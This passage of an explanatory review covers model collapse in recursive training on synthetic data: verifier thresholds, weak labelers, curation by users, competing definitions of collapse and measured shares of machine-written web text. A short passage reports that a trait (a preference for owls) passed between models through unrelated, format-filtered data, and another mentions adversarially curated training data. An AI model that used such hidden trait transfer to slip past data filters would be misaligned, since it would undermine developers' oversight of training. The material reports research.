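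The example also assumes perfect copying, which the experiments on collapse give good reason to doubt. Suppose each new model loses a tenth of the right answers in its training data. With an acceptance ratio of 9, the share of right answers then settles at 89% instead of approaching 100%. With a ratio of 2, it settles at 80%, and with a ratio of 1.1, it falls towards zero, because checking adds fewer right answers each round than copying loses.

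### Eigenvalues and news summaries

Feng and colleagues first measured how often a model's output contains accurate answers. They trained a transformer on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues of 5-by-5 matrices, a problem whose answers a program can check. When the model gave one answer per matrix, 20.2% of its answers were within 1% of the correct values. When it kept fifty candidate answers per matrix, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of the matrices. But the candidate the model ranked highest was that accurate for only 19.2% of them, so the model often failed to pick out the good answers it had produced.

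They then worked out how good a verifier has to be in a task with two possible labels. If the generator's labels are wrong with probability p, and the verifier keeps right labels with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ, then a classifier trained on unlimited accepted data becomes perfectly accurate when

p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

Above that threshold, it learns the opposite of the truth. For the verifier in the worked example, ψ/φ is 1/9 and the threshold is 0.9, so a generator that is wrong 70% of the time is good enough. Without any checking, the threshold is 0.5. The switch is abrupt because a simple classifier follows the majority, so with enough data it needs only slightly more right labels than wrong ones in the accepted set. With the same 70% generator, a model that reproduced the whole mixture would still give wrong answers 21% of the time.

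The threshold is less sharp with real datasets because they are finite. In simulations, one of the weaker verifiers gave its best results with about 10,000 accepted examples, and training on more made the model worse. The model probably learned the verifier's mistakes more precisely from the larger dataset. Similarly, in *Strong Model Collapse*, adding data from a fixed mixture can't remove the error floor.

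For the eigenvalue task, Feng and colleagues built verifiers of varying quality. Each kept every answer within 1% of the truth and let through a chosen fraction of the others. They trained new transformers from scratch on between one and ten million accepted answers. Without checking, the new model did worse than its generator even with ten million examples, fifty times the generator's training set. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. The new model began to beat its generator at a threshold value of about 0.65, so the verifier could let through about 54% of the wrong answers and still break even. The theory predicts break-even at the generator's error rate, about 80%. The match is rough, which isn't surprising because the theorem is about two labels and this task has a huge number of possible answers.

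Summarising news is a harder case because there is no single right answer. The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on an eighth of 307,000 articles with professionally written summaries, then had it summarise the full set. They scored the output with Rouge-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with the professional one, and compared several ways of choosing which summaries to train on.

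Picking the summaries closest to the professional ones worked best. A model trained on the top eighth outperformed one trained on all the professional summaries. But this verifier could compare against the professional summary of every article, so the result doesn't show that a developer could do without professional summaries. A model trained on randomly selected summaries did worse than the generator when the number of examples was the same, and nearly matched it when there were more.

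The other two verifiers selected the summaries to which they assigned the highest probability. One was a Llama 3 model that Feng's group had fine-tuned. It summarised better than the generator, but its selections worked about as well as random ones. The other was the generator itself, Llama 2, and the model trained on its selections beat it. A stronger model is therefore not automatically better at selecting from a weaker one's work. Feng and colleagues recommend estimating a verifier's threshold before training, since it tracked the final results in all their experiments. The estimate requires some examples with known answers.

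Llama 2's success at choosing its own training data is also weaker evidence of self-improvement than it seems. The generator had trained on only an eighth of the articles, so the new model saw many that were new to the loop, and selection changed which of them it learned from. In the eigenvalue task, where the model chose among its own answers to the same question, its choices didn't help.

### Adding a weak source of new answers

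Filtering alone can't supply an answer that the model never gives. *Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) analysed a loop that gets such answers from outside the model. In each round, the model makes several attempts at every question and a checker keeps the correct ones. Questions without a correct attempt go to a "weak labeler", such as a person or another program, which has to answer at least some fraction β of them correctly. Nobody needs to know which of its answers are right. The developer adds all of them to the training pool with a small fixed total weight, along with the model's checked answers, and trains the next model on the pool.

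They proved that the loop can bring the share of wrong answers as close to zero as desired, however small β is. Suppose the labeler gets only one answer in ten right, there are 7,000 questions, and the developer wants at most 1% wrong answers. Their formulas give 74 rounds with 175 attempts per question in each round. The loop works because one right answer from the labeler is enough to start it. After that, the model sometimes gives the right answer, the checker finds it, and the pool gains another correct copy in every later round.

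This fails if β is zero or the labeler's answers have no weight, because a model that starts out wrong on every question would then have no way of finding a right answer.

The proof borrows from boosting, a classic method in machine learning. Its best-known form, AdaBoost, trains a series of classifiers that are each only slightly better than guessing. Each one concentrates on the examples its predecessors got wrong, and a vote among all of them can be very accurate. Amin and colleagues instead use weak data and a learner strong enough to fit its training data perfectly. Their loop directs the labeler's effort to the questions the model still fails.

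They tested the idea on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with 7,000 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K and 374 short Python exercises from MBPP. Each looping version ran for five rounds.

| Training method | Maths test | Python test | Python training problems solved in one try | Solved within 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.9% | 27.4% | 22.7% | 69.8% |
| One round on human answers | 36.9% | 25.8% | 92.5% | 99.7% |
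| Unchecked model output | 15.3% | 19.4% | 22.7% | 39.6% |
| Checked model output | 37.1% | 32.0% | 62.6% | 69.0% |
| Checked output plus weak answers | 44.6% | 32.8% | 69.0% | 84.0% |

The unchecked loop made the model worse, as collapse research would predict. Checking the output made the loop improve the model instead, and on the maths test this worked as well as training on human solutions.

The last two columns show that checked output almost tripled the share of training exercises the model solved in one try, but didn't raise the share it could solve within 32 tries. Filtering made the model much more reliable on problems it could already solve, but didn't increase the number it could solve. Adding weak answers raised the share solved within 32 tries to 84%, but made little difference on unseen Python exercises, perhaps because there were so few to learn from.

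The weak labeler in these tests was the original Gemma model, which had a fixed number of attempts and used them all on the problems that remained unsolved. As fewer problems remained, each received more attempts. The checker also helped choose which of the labeler's answers to use, which the theorem doesn't require. So the extra gain came largely from searching harder where the model was failing, which a reliable check made possible.

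The theorem assumes that the checker never makes a mistake on the model's answers and that β doesn't shrink as the easy questions disappear. Amin and colleagues expect that people working alone would get far fewer questions right once only hard ones were left. They think people who correct nearly right answers from an improving model could keep β from shrinking.

### Selection by users

Selection also happens without a developer planning it. Image generators such as Midjourney often offer four versions of a picture, and users choose one to enlarge and share. JourneyDB is a public collection of generated images that users picked in this way. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied what happens when models train repeatedly on such choices.

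They assume that a user's chance of choosing each candidate is proportional to a weight that reflects how much the user likes it. If there are many candidates, training on the chosen images multiplies each image's probability by its weight and divides it by the average weight. Each round therefore multiplies the odds between two kinds of image by the ratio of their weights, just as it does for right and wrong answers. Suppose 10% of a model's landscapes show a sunset, and users like those twice as much as the rest. The share rises to 18% after one round, 47% after three and 99% after ten. With only a few candidates the change is slower, because choosing one image out of four can't make any image more than four times as common.

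The average reward, a measure of how much users like the output, rises each round by an amount that depends on how much the reward varies between images. Over time, the variation vanishes and only the images with the highest reward remain. Ferbach and colleagues compare this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to produce what people prefer, with a penalty for straying from the original model. When users choose among many candidates, t rounds of selection have the same effect as that method with a penalty weight of 1/t, so the penalty weakens as the loop continues.

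They demonstrated the collapse with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. When a program selected images by how much they looked like aeroplanes, the model was drawing almost nothing else within ten rounds. When images were instead selected by how confidently the program could classify them, whatever the class, the average confidence rose, but the classes became more and more unequal because some are easier to recognise than others. Selection can therefore eliminate a class even when the rule doesn't mention it.

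Adding real data stopped this. With two real images for every selected synthetic one, the ten classes stayed roughly equal in size, and the reward still rose before levelling off. Ferbach and colleagues also proved a limit on how far such a mixture can drift from the real distribution. When users choose among four candidates, the proof applies only if synthetic images make up less than a quarter of the training set.

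Users may be dishonest, and their tastes may change. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) applies the analysis to malicious selection and finds that a limited amount of real data isn't enough to defend against it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets users' preferences change along with the model whose output they see. The loop can then shift people's preferences as well as the model's output, though real data still have a steadying effect.

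### Verifiers that share the generator's errors

The worked example assumes that the verifier's mistakes are random, so every wrong answer has the same 10% chance of passing, but mistakes are often systematic. Suppose the verifier always accepts one kind of wrong answer, which makes up 7% of the first model's output, and rejects every other kind. It still accepts 10% of wrong answers overall, and the first round still gives a set that is 79% right. But all the remaining errors are now of the kind the verifier always accepts, while it still rejects 10% of right answers. The share of right answers drops to 78% in the second round, 60% in the tenth and 30% in the twenty-second, which is the first model's share. With a verifier like this, the developer should stop after one round.

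A 2025 study by Bingji Yi and others generalises this result. According to the summary in *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026), an external verifier brings early gains that later level off or reverse unless the verifier is perfectly reliable. This is a serious objection to long loops, though much less so to short ones. It is also a reason a developer might change verifiers between rounds, since one may catch an error that another missed.

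A model that judges its own output is especially likely to make the same errors when judging as when writing. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reports that models' attempts to refine their own text usually stop helping after a few tries, and that models often fail to correct a mistake even when someone points it out. Flawed reflection can also make a model hold on to a false answer more firmly.

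Even a perfect check on correctness may miss some properties of the output. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes experiments in which researchers gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate data unrelated to owls. A second model trained on the data acquired the preference, although the researchers had filtered the data for proper formatting. This happened only when the two models came from the same original model, as they do in a loop that repeatedly fine-tunes one model. Xie and Hu say that nobody has yet established whether such traits survive several rounds.

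### Selection that narrows the distribution

Even a verifier that accepts few wrong answers can reduce variety among the right ones. Suppose 29 in every 30 correct solutions use a common method and one uses a rare method. If the verifier accepts 90% of the common solutions but only 45% of the rare ones because they look strange, the odds against the rare method double each round, from 29 to 1 to 928 to 1 after five rounds. Accuracy rises meanwhile, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not notice the loss of variety.

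Reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check, can have the same effect. The review *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes studies in which a language model's output became much less varied early in training. Some narrowing is desirable, since the model should stop giving wrong answers. But if its output narrows too early, the model no longer tries alternatives it could learn from, and improvement stalls.

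Work from 2026 suggests that selection can also speed up collapse. Sumit and colleagues cite a study by Xinbao Qiao and others, which found that this happens when the selected data are biased. The result differs from Feng's because of what the selection rule favours. Selecting correct answers corrects the generator's errors, while selecting typical ones reinforces its existing tendencies.

The harm can begin before any model is fitted. Many scientific datasets have far more variables than observations, so analysts first rank the variables by how strongly each relates to the outcome and discard the rest. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) studies what happens when successive models supply the outcomes. The ranking reflects the relationships the latest model has learned, so analysts may discard variables that matter. No later model can use a discarded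 variable, however well the developer trains it.

In Zhang and Chen's theoretical setting, each model learns from fewer examples than there are variables. When the variables are unrelated and there are nine examples for every ten variables, each generation keeps on average 90% of the signal passed to it, so only 35% of the original is left after ten. A relevant variable survives screening only if its advantage over irrelevant ones is large compared with the error in measuring that advantage. Zhang and Chen saw the same drift in a real dataset with 71 observations of 4,088 genes. Three screening methods chose increasingly different variables as the labels passed through more generations, and models fitted to those variables made larger errors even when the final fit used real labels.

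Keeping a fixed share of real labels preserved part of the original signal. Accumulating all earlier data could avoid the problem, but only if the relevant variables still ranked above the others in the pooled data. If the ranking has already reversed, a larger sample only strengthens the evidence for the wrong order.

### Tasks with no dependable check

Mathematics and programming suit this approach because a program can often check an answer with little compute. Nobody has an equivalent check for essays, advice or historical judgement. The summarisation experiment shows the difficulty: the most obvious verifier, a better model, added almost nothing without the professional summaries.

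One possible reply is to filter the output by the model's own confidence. In *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that this can prevent collapse without any outside check. In their method, the original model scores several candidate answers to each question and stays fixed throughout, so the scoring standard can't drift as the output changes. But preventing collapse is a weaker result than improving the model, and a fixed model can still give high confidence to wrong answers.

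Sumit and colleagues tested a simpler version in which the current model keeps the half of its answers that it is most confident in. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, on its own answers to 3,000 trivia questions for five rounds. The model's confidence matched its accuracy at the start. Training on the most confident half left it overconfident by 4.6 percentage points, while training on a random half left its confidence and accuracy almost equal. The comparison comes from a single run, so it suggests a risk but doesn't establish one.

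Even without selection, the ordinary loop in this study made the model's most confident answers less accurate. Accuracy on the most confident fifth of answers fell from 86.7% to 80%, while overall accuracy hardly changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%. A developer who used confidence as a verifier would be relying on the answers that had become less reliable.

### Ignoring what the model already predicts well

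Another method also works without a verifier, but does nearly the opposite of keeping confident answers. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) described it in a preprint, *ForTIFAI*. In *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*, Parker (September 2026) reported on a study in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence* that used the method to change the training procedure so that models could tolerate more synthetic data.

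Truncated cross-entropy is based on the observation that a model's own text is unusually easy for it to predict. In ordinary training, every token contributes to the loss, including those the model already predicts with near certainty. Truncated cross-entropy sets the loss to zero for any token to which the model gives a probability above a threshold, usually 0.9. The model then learns only from tokens it is less sure of, which more often come from the tail of the distribution or from human writing. The developer doesn't need to know which text is synthetic.

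A bell curve shows why this could help. Suppose biased sampling removes 10% of the variance in each generation. Discarding the tenth of the samples closest to the mean raises the variance of the rest by about 11%, which makes up for the loss. If the developer discards too many each time, the variance grows without limit, so the fraction discarded has to be about right.

Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues tested the method on two models with about a billion parameters each, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. In each of six stages, the latest model rewrote all the earlier training data, and the researchers added a new batch of real text. The real share fell from 100% in the first stage to about a sixth in the last. The researchers then tested the models on facts from the original text and counted a model as failed when its accuracy on the oldest batch dropped below 75%, where guessing would give 50%. Llama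 failed between the first and second rewriting with ordinary training, but lasted about three rewritings with the truncated loss.

This is the source of the widely reported claim that the method lets models tolerate 2.3 times as much synthetic data. The claim rests on one kind of test and an arbitrary cut-off, and the preprint's own conclusion gives 1.7. The results on standard benchmarks are weaker. On Wikipedia text, Llama's average score fell from 65.9% to 59.4% with ordinary training and from 67.8% to 61.1% with the truncated loss. The truncated loss was about two points better before any synthetic data entered the loop, and the decline was no smaller. Gemma's scores followed the same pattern. On a dataset that mixed Wikipedia with maths and common-sense questions, the truncated loss reduced Llama's decline slightly, from 5.8 points to 5.1.

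Sumit and colleagues included the method in their five-round test. It kept the model's confidence within about two points of its accuracy, compared with five points of overconfidence after ordinary training. It made no difference to accuracy, which declined little even with ordinary training. They traced the overconfidence to training on each answer twice and never sampling the least probable words, both ordinary choices in the loop. When they trained once on each answer and sampled from the full distribution, with no special loss function, the model's output stayed as varied after four rounds as at the start. They ran that version only once.

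## How the answer depends on the definition of collapse and the baseline

Researchers in this dispute often agree about what happened to a model's error but disagree about whether the model collapsed. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to inconsistent use of the term "model collapse". They manually reviewed 28 papers on the subject and checked whether each defined the term, either mathematically or with a precise description separate from its results. Many did neither. Across the 28 papers they found eight meanings, sometimes several in one paper.

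### Eight meanings

Three of the meanings concern test loss, four concern the shape of the distribution a model learns, and one concerns the scaling law. The last two columns give Schaeffer and colleagues' conclusions about the linear regression loop, in which each model learns from its predecessor's noisy answers.

| What changes | What counts as collapse | Replace | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
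| Test loss | It rises catastrophically | yes | no |
| Test loss | It rises at all, compared with training on real data alone | yes | yes |
| Test loss | It grows without limit over the generations | yes | no |
| Shape | The variance shrinks towards zero | no | no |
| Shape | Whole clusters of the data disappear or blur together | no | no |
| Shape | The tail disappears | no | no |
| Shape | The model produces things that real data would never contain | no | no |
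| Scaling law | Extra data stops reducing the loss at the usual rate | yes | yes |

Researchers rarely say how large an increase in error has to be before it is catastrophic. Schaeffer and colleagues list *Strong Model Collapse* under both "catastrophic" and "any" increase, although a tiny increase would meet only the second definition.

The answer for the scaling law depends on how the data grow. Under accumulate, making every generation twice as large roughly halves the error, as it would with real data. If the extra examples come from running the loop for more generations, the error doesn't fall at all, and only in this case is the "yes" for accumulate right.

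The list of eight may not be complete, because Gerstgrasser and colleagues had already named four kinds of failure, including "collapse to uniformity", which has no clear counterpart on it.

### One error curve, two verdicts

The clearest clash over definitions concerns the StyleGAN2 faces. The error, measured by FID, doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad's group saw this as collapse, and Gerstgrasser's group saw it as a plateau. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the first group implicitly defined collapse as any increase in error, and the second as unlimited growth in error.

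Differences in definition explain the different labels, but not the whole disagreement. Alemohammad's group claimed that real data only delays the decline. Whether that is true depends on what happens in later generations, not on how collapse is defined.

Defining collapse as "growth without limit" ignores how large the error gets. In the regression loop with a growing, entirely synthetic dataset, the error never stops rising, but after a million generations it is only about 14 times the first model's. That loop counts as collapse, while one whose error levelled off at 100 times the first model's would not. Kazdan's group, which shares several researchers with Gerstgrasser's, found a case of unlimited growth in a method that estimates smooth densities, but dismissed it as happening at "a rate so glacial that it doesn't pose a practical concern".

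Gerstgrasser and colleagues use two standards. In their experiments, collapse means "notably worsening error", and in their proofs it means error that grows to infinity, however slowly. The slowly rising error of their face generators when data accumulate could count as collapse by the first standard, but it is too early to tell whether it meets the second.

### A second reading of the *Nature* results

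Schaeffer and colleagues cite the 2023 preprint by Shumailov and colleagues as an example of a single paper using "collapse" in more than one sense. The preprint defines early collapse as the loss of a distribution's tail and late collapse as the blurring of its clusters, but its theorem about bell curves concerns a distance that grows without limit.

The distance in the theorem is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. For two bell curves, its square is the sum of a part for the gap between the means and a part for the difference in spread. The part for spread stays bounded on average, so the growth must come from the means. Schaeffer and colleagues write that the part for spread goes to zero, but if the variance vanishes, this part approaches the original variance. Their argument needs only that it stays bounded.

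Each model estimates the mean from M samples and misses by a random amount, whose average square is the current variance divided by M. The next model starts from the wrong mean and adds its own miss. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, gives the total. After n generations, the average squared distance between the current mean and the original one is

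original variance × n/M

With a variance of 1 and 100 samples per generation, the expected squared error of the mean is 1 after a hundred generations and 100 after ten thousand, which corresponds to ten standard deviations. The error grows because the mean drifts, not because the tails vanish, and it would grow even if the spread never changed.

However, a few extreme runs dominate this average. Suresh and colleagues showed that the mean settles in a typical run, and Ott proved that the distance does too.

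If the sample size M is large, the mean's final distance from its starting point, in original standard deviations, follows Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom. Half of all runs end within 0.82 standard deviations of the original mean, and one in twenty ends more than 4.3 away. The distribution has infinite variance, so the average squared distance never stops growing. The distribution doesn't depend on M, so a larger sample delays the drift but doesn't reduce its final size.

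Schaeffer and colleagues are therefore right that the mean causes the divergence, but in a typical run the loss of variance stops the mean from moving. Such a run ends with almost no variance and a mean somewhat off centre. That fits the idea of late collapse better than their account suggests, and it fits the published definition better still. The *Nature* article no longer mentions blurred clusters and says instead that the final distribution often has "substantially reduced variance". The other half of the theorem proves that the variance goes to zero, which is an example of such a reduction.

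In linear regression, by contrast, the noise in each generation stays the same size, so the drift never slows down. Ott proved that when each generation's data replaces the previous data and there are at least three features, the error grows without limit in almost every run. "The error diverges" therefore describes almost every run in regression, but the average across runs in the bell-curve loop.

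Schaeffer and colleagues also reexamined the experiment on OPT-125m, a small language model. In the preprint's graph, perplexity on real text rises at first, then falls and levels off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. They conclude that the experiment doesn't show unlimited growth, blurred clusters or a vanishing tail. It does show later models producing things that real data would not contain, because they wrote text that the first model would almost never have produced.

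The plateau may be higher than suggested. The *Nature* article reports that, without real data, perplexity rises by 20 to 28 points, or 59% to 82% from the first model's 34. An experiment of nine generations also can't rule out slow growth in perplexity later.

Their conclusion about the tail is the least secure. A plateau in perplexity is poor evidence that the tail survived, because the average gives rare words little weight. The growing share of highly probable text in later generations suggests that it did not. A direct test would measure how well each generation predicts rare words, and neither group reports one.

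### Which model to compare with

The bounded error of Gerstgrasser and colleagues and the error floor in *Strong Model Collapse* both describe an error that levels off above zero. They look like opposite results because the baselines differ. Gerstgrasser and colleagues compare each model with the first one, while *Strong Model Collapse* compares each model with one trained on the same number of examples, all of them real.

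In the regression example with 100 features, 1,101 examples per generation and a noise variance of 1, the pool holds 11,010 examples after ten generations and the error is 0.155. If all of those examples were real, the error would be 100/(11,010 − 101), or about 0.009.

| Generation | Examples in the pool | Error under accumulate | Error if all were real | Compared with first model | Compared with all-real model |
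|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,101 | 0.100 | 0.100 | same | same |
| 2 | 2,202 | 0.125 | 0.048 | 1.25 times | 2.6 times |
| 10 | 11,010 | 0.155 | 0.0092 | 1.55 times | 17 times |
| 100 | 110,100 | 0.163 | 0.00091 | 1.63 times | 180 times |

The ratio to the first model never passes 1.645, while the ratio to the all-real model grows roughly linearly with the number of generations, without limit. Both sides could cite this table as support. The error also stays bounded without Gerstgrasser's simplification that every generation answers the same questions. Ott proved this for the case where each generation gets new questions, and in this example the error would be 0.152 at generation 10.

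The same change of baseline reverses the conclusion of *Strong Model Collapse*. In the regression with 1% synthetic data, the error falls from 0.0103 with 100 examples per feature to 0.00011 with 100,000, a more than ninetyfold drop. The model trained on more data has therefore not collapsed in Gerstgrasser's sense, although its error is eleven times that of a model trained on 100,000 real examples per feature.

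Dey and Donoho's efficiency figures also depend on the baseline. Under accumulate, the tenth model does as well as a model trained on 64,500 real examples. Its efficiency is therefore 64.5% relative to the original 100,000 real examples, but only about 6% relative to a million real examples, the size of the pool it was trained on.

The right baseline depends on what data the developer could have had instead. If model output is crowding out writing that people would otherwise have posted, the all-real model shows what the developer has lost. But a developer who has already used all the real data can't obtain 11,010 real examples, so the fair comparison is with a model trained on the 1,101 that exist. By that standard, accumulating synthetic data does limited harm. Discarding all of it would bring the error in the example back down from 0.155 to 0.1.

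### How long total collapse takes

Several of the eight meanings describe what happens after infinitely many generations, and Schaeffer and colleagues object that researchers often leave out how long it takes to get there. They estimated the time to total collapse, when only one outcome is left, for the counting model under replace, in which each generation is a random sample of the last. They say the expected number of generations is proportional to the sample size multiplied by the entropy of the original distribution. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and for N equally likely outcomes it is the logarithm of N. They conclude that with roughly a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse.

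The entropy factor is correct for two outcomes but not for more. Biologists have studied the same process as a model of genetic drift, and their analysis gives an upper limit on the average time until only one outcome remains. Each item is a copy of some item in the previous generation, so it has a line of ancestors. Two separate lines meet in any given generation with probability 1/D, where D is the sample size. Traced backwards, all the lines merge into a single ancestor after about 2D generations on average. All of that ancestor's descendants are the same outcome, so the limit holds however many outcomes there were at the start.

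The expected time to total collapse, for a large sample, is

−2D × the sum of (1 − p) ln(1 − p) over all outcomes

where p is an outcome's original probability. Entropy has the same form with p in place of 1 − p. With two outcomes the formulas agree, because 1 − p for one outcome is p for the other. They separate quickly as outcomes are added:

| Equally likely outcomes | Expected generations | Entropy formula, scaled to agree at two outcomes |
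|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.39 × D | 1.39 × D |
| 10 | 1.90 × D | 4.6 × D |
| 100 | 1.99 × D | 9.2 × D |
| 50,000 | 2.00 × D | 21.6 × D |

Schaeffer and colleagues report that simulations starting from equally likely outcomes confirmed their formula, a result that is hard to reconcile with this limit. Suresh and colleagues also find that the number of generations to total collapse is on the order of the sample size, with no entropy factor. The correction hardly changes the practical conclusion, because with a quadrillion tokens per generation, total collapse would still take about two quadrillion generations.

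The claim about the *onset* of collapse is a more serious problem, because rare outcomes begin to disappear in the first generation, and a larger corpus protects them only if it contains more copies. By Suresh and colleagues' formula, a fact that appears three times in human-written text has a 50% chance of disappearing within about seven generations, whether the corpus holds a million tokens or a quadrillion.

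In the bag of 60 red, 30 blue, 9 green and 1 gold balls, gold is more likely than not to be gone after two generations, and green after about 25. The bag takes about 142 generations on average to reach a single colour.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that total collapse is only the most extreme outcome, and they simulated how entropy falls before that point. Entropy, like perplexity, gives little weight to rare outcomes. If the gold ball disappears and the other colours keep their proportions, the bag's entropy falls only from 0.93 to 0.88.

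A loop that must eventually collapse can run for thousands of generations with little sign of it, as a simulation by Ott shows. Ott proved that in the bell-curve loop under replace, the variance goes to zero if the reciprocals of the sample sizes add up to infinity, and otherwise has a chance of surviving. To illustrate survival, Ott let the sample size in generation i grow as i × log i, and almost no run lost its variance in 2,000 generations. But the reciprocals of i × log i also add up to infinity, though extremely slowly, so by Ott's theorem the variance must eventually vanish. For a single variable, a typical run would need nearly a billion more generations to lose a further 63% of its variance.

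### Objections to the re-reading

Schaeffer and colleagues end with a forecast for future models trained on web data. They describe the forecast as an average of published results weighted by realism. They expect no catastrophic or unlimited rise in test loss, but they expect models to lose some of the tail and some clusters of the data. They can't say how much will be lost or how fast.

The weights are a matter of judgement, and some of the people who chose them have an interest in the outcome. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Sanmi Koyejo, who wrote the paper with Alvan Arulandu, had also worked on the studies showing that accumulating data keeps the error bounded, and they rate that workflow as more realistic than replacing older data. They acknowledge that readers may think they chose the wrong conditions, ignored settings other than pre-training (the initial training of a model on a large body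 of text), or assigned papers to the wrong definitions. They also acknowledge that others may prefer to be overcautious, because careless generation could fill the web with poor text that blocks later progress.

Another weakness is that the evidence for accumulating data mostly concerns test loss. Schaeffer and colleagues say they knew of no work connecting the other meanings of collapse to assumptions about what happens to old data. Ott has since made that connection for variance, proving that a bell curve keeps some of its spread when data accumulate. But a bell curve has no separate facts or groups to lose, so the proof doesn't show whether a language model would keep the tail of its distribution.

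Schaeffer and colleagues propose that researchers report a "model collapse profile", which would show separately how each kind of damage develops. A search company might worry most about invented facts, while losing the tail of the distribution would harm marginalised groups most. A bounded test loss would not rule out either problem.

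## How much training data is synthetic, and what developers do with it

The forecast by Schaeffer and colleagues depends on which experiments resemble real training. They judged this against five trends in how companies pre-train their largest models. Computing power and the amount of data are growing, and better filters are raising the quality of the data. Synthetic text accumulates alongside human text instead of replacing it, and the human share of the total is falling.

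### How the experiments differ from practice

The *Nature* experiment trained OPT-125m, a model with 125 million parameters, on Wikitext-2. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025), which used a similar set-up, estimates that current commercial models probably have trillions of parameters and learn from about a million times as much text. Companies also keep their old data and filter what they train on, while the experiment did neither. The experiment generated text with beam search, whereas commercial chatbots usually sample words at random.

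Small model size probably didn't cause the collapse. Kazdan's group saw loss rise in much larger models too, and when Hodel and West trained models recursively, one with 350 million parameters degraded more than one with 125 million. Beam search wasn't essential either, since Gu's models lost variety without it. Discarding the old data matters most, because error stays bounded in most tests that keep it.

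The effect of filtering is hard to judge from outside the companies. According to Transformer's *Synthetic data is more useful than you think* (2024), companies test generated answers automatically, especially in maths and programming, or have people pick out the good ones. Meta used synthetic examples in Llama 3.1 to fill gaps in human data, such as long documents, less common languages and web search.

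Some of the reassuring results also rest on unusual conditions. Bertrand's stability proof assumes that each model starts from its predecessor's parameters, and Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no leading developer who built new models that way. The same objection applies to the worst result from Gu's group. Zhu and others propose replacing only some of the human answers with synthetic ones in each round. Their proof requires the number of replacements to shrink by a fixed proportion every round, but in a test with GPT-2 the number fell only slightly.

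### How much of the web is machine-written

The largest measurement comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots of the web taken between January 2019 and August 2026, and kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text. They estimate that by August 2026 language models had written or revised text on about 24% of such pages, up from almost none before 2022. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and has risen by 8.1 points a year since.

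In Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) reported a much lower figure. They drew 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots, and a detector found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of the July 2026 pages. Visokay and colleagues estimated 32.8% for English-only pages, although they used the same archive and the same main detector, an open model from Pangram.

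Some of the gap comes from machine text that the detector misses. If a share θ of pages is machine-written, and a detector catches a fraction s of those pages and wrongly flags a fraction f of the others, then

θ = (flagged share − f)/(s − f)

Pew's detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, which gives its false positive rate. If it also catches 72% of machine text, as in one of Visokay's benchmark tests, the true share of pages with machine text is about 13% rather than 10%. Short pages may account for more of the gap between Pew's and Visokay's estimates. Pages that fail Visokay's length rule make up 42% of Common Crawl's captures, and Pew describes no such rule. If none of these short pages contained machine text, the share among longer pages would be about 22%.

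The remaining difference may come from the detector's settings. Visokay's group used a setting that flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, so Pew's stricter setting probably catches less than 72% of machine text. It would have to catch only about half to explain the whole gap. However, Pew also ran 62,370 pages through Pangram's commercial detector, which generally misses less, and got similar totals. Visokay's group gives a credible interval of 22.9% to 24.4% for its overall estimate, but this covers only the errors included in its model. For English pages, the evidence supports a range from a tenth to a third.

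Machine-written text is more common on new pages. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled newly published sites from the Internet Archive and classed about 35% of those from mid-2025 as AI-generated or AI-assisted. Pew found the same share among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, but only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) counted whole sites whose prose is mostly machine-written.

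| Source | What it counts | Date | Machine-written share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Longer pages in any language | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Longer pages in English only | August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published sites | Mid-2025 | 35% |
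| He and Govindan | English-language sites that are mostly machine-written | January to July 2026 | At least 21% |

These studies don't settle whether the flow of new machine text is still growing. Visokay and colleagues mention a study by the firm Graphite, which found that the machine-written share of new English articles stayed roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026. Even if the share is stable, the total amount of machine text online can still grow as new pages are added. A detector that misses the latest models' writing could also make a growing share look stable.

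A developer can avoid much machine text by favouring prominent sites. Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by PageRank, a score that is higher for sites that other important sites link to. Models had written or revised text on 11.6% of pages in the top group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% in the bottom group. The two lowest groups accounted for 79% of the growth since 2021. But they also contain the Swedish rabbit breeders, Florida lodges and personal pages that supply much of the tail of human writing.

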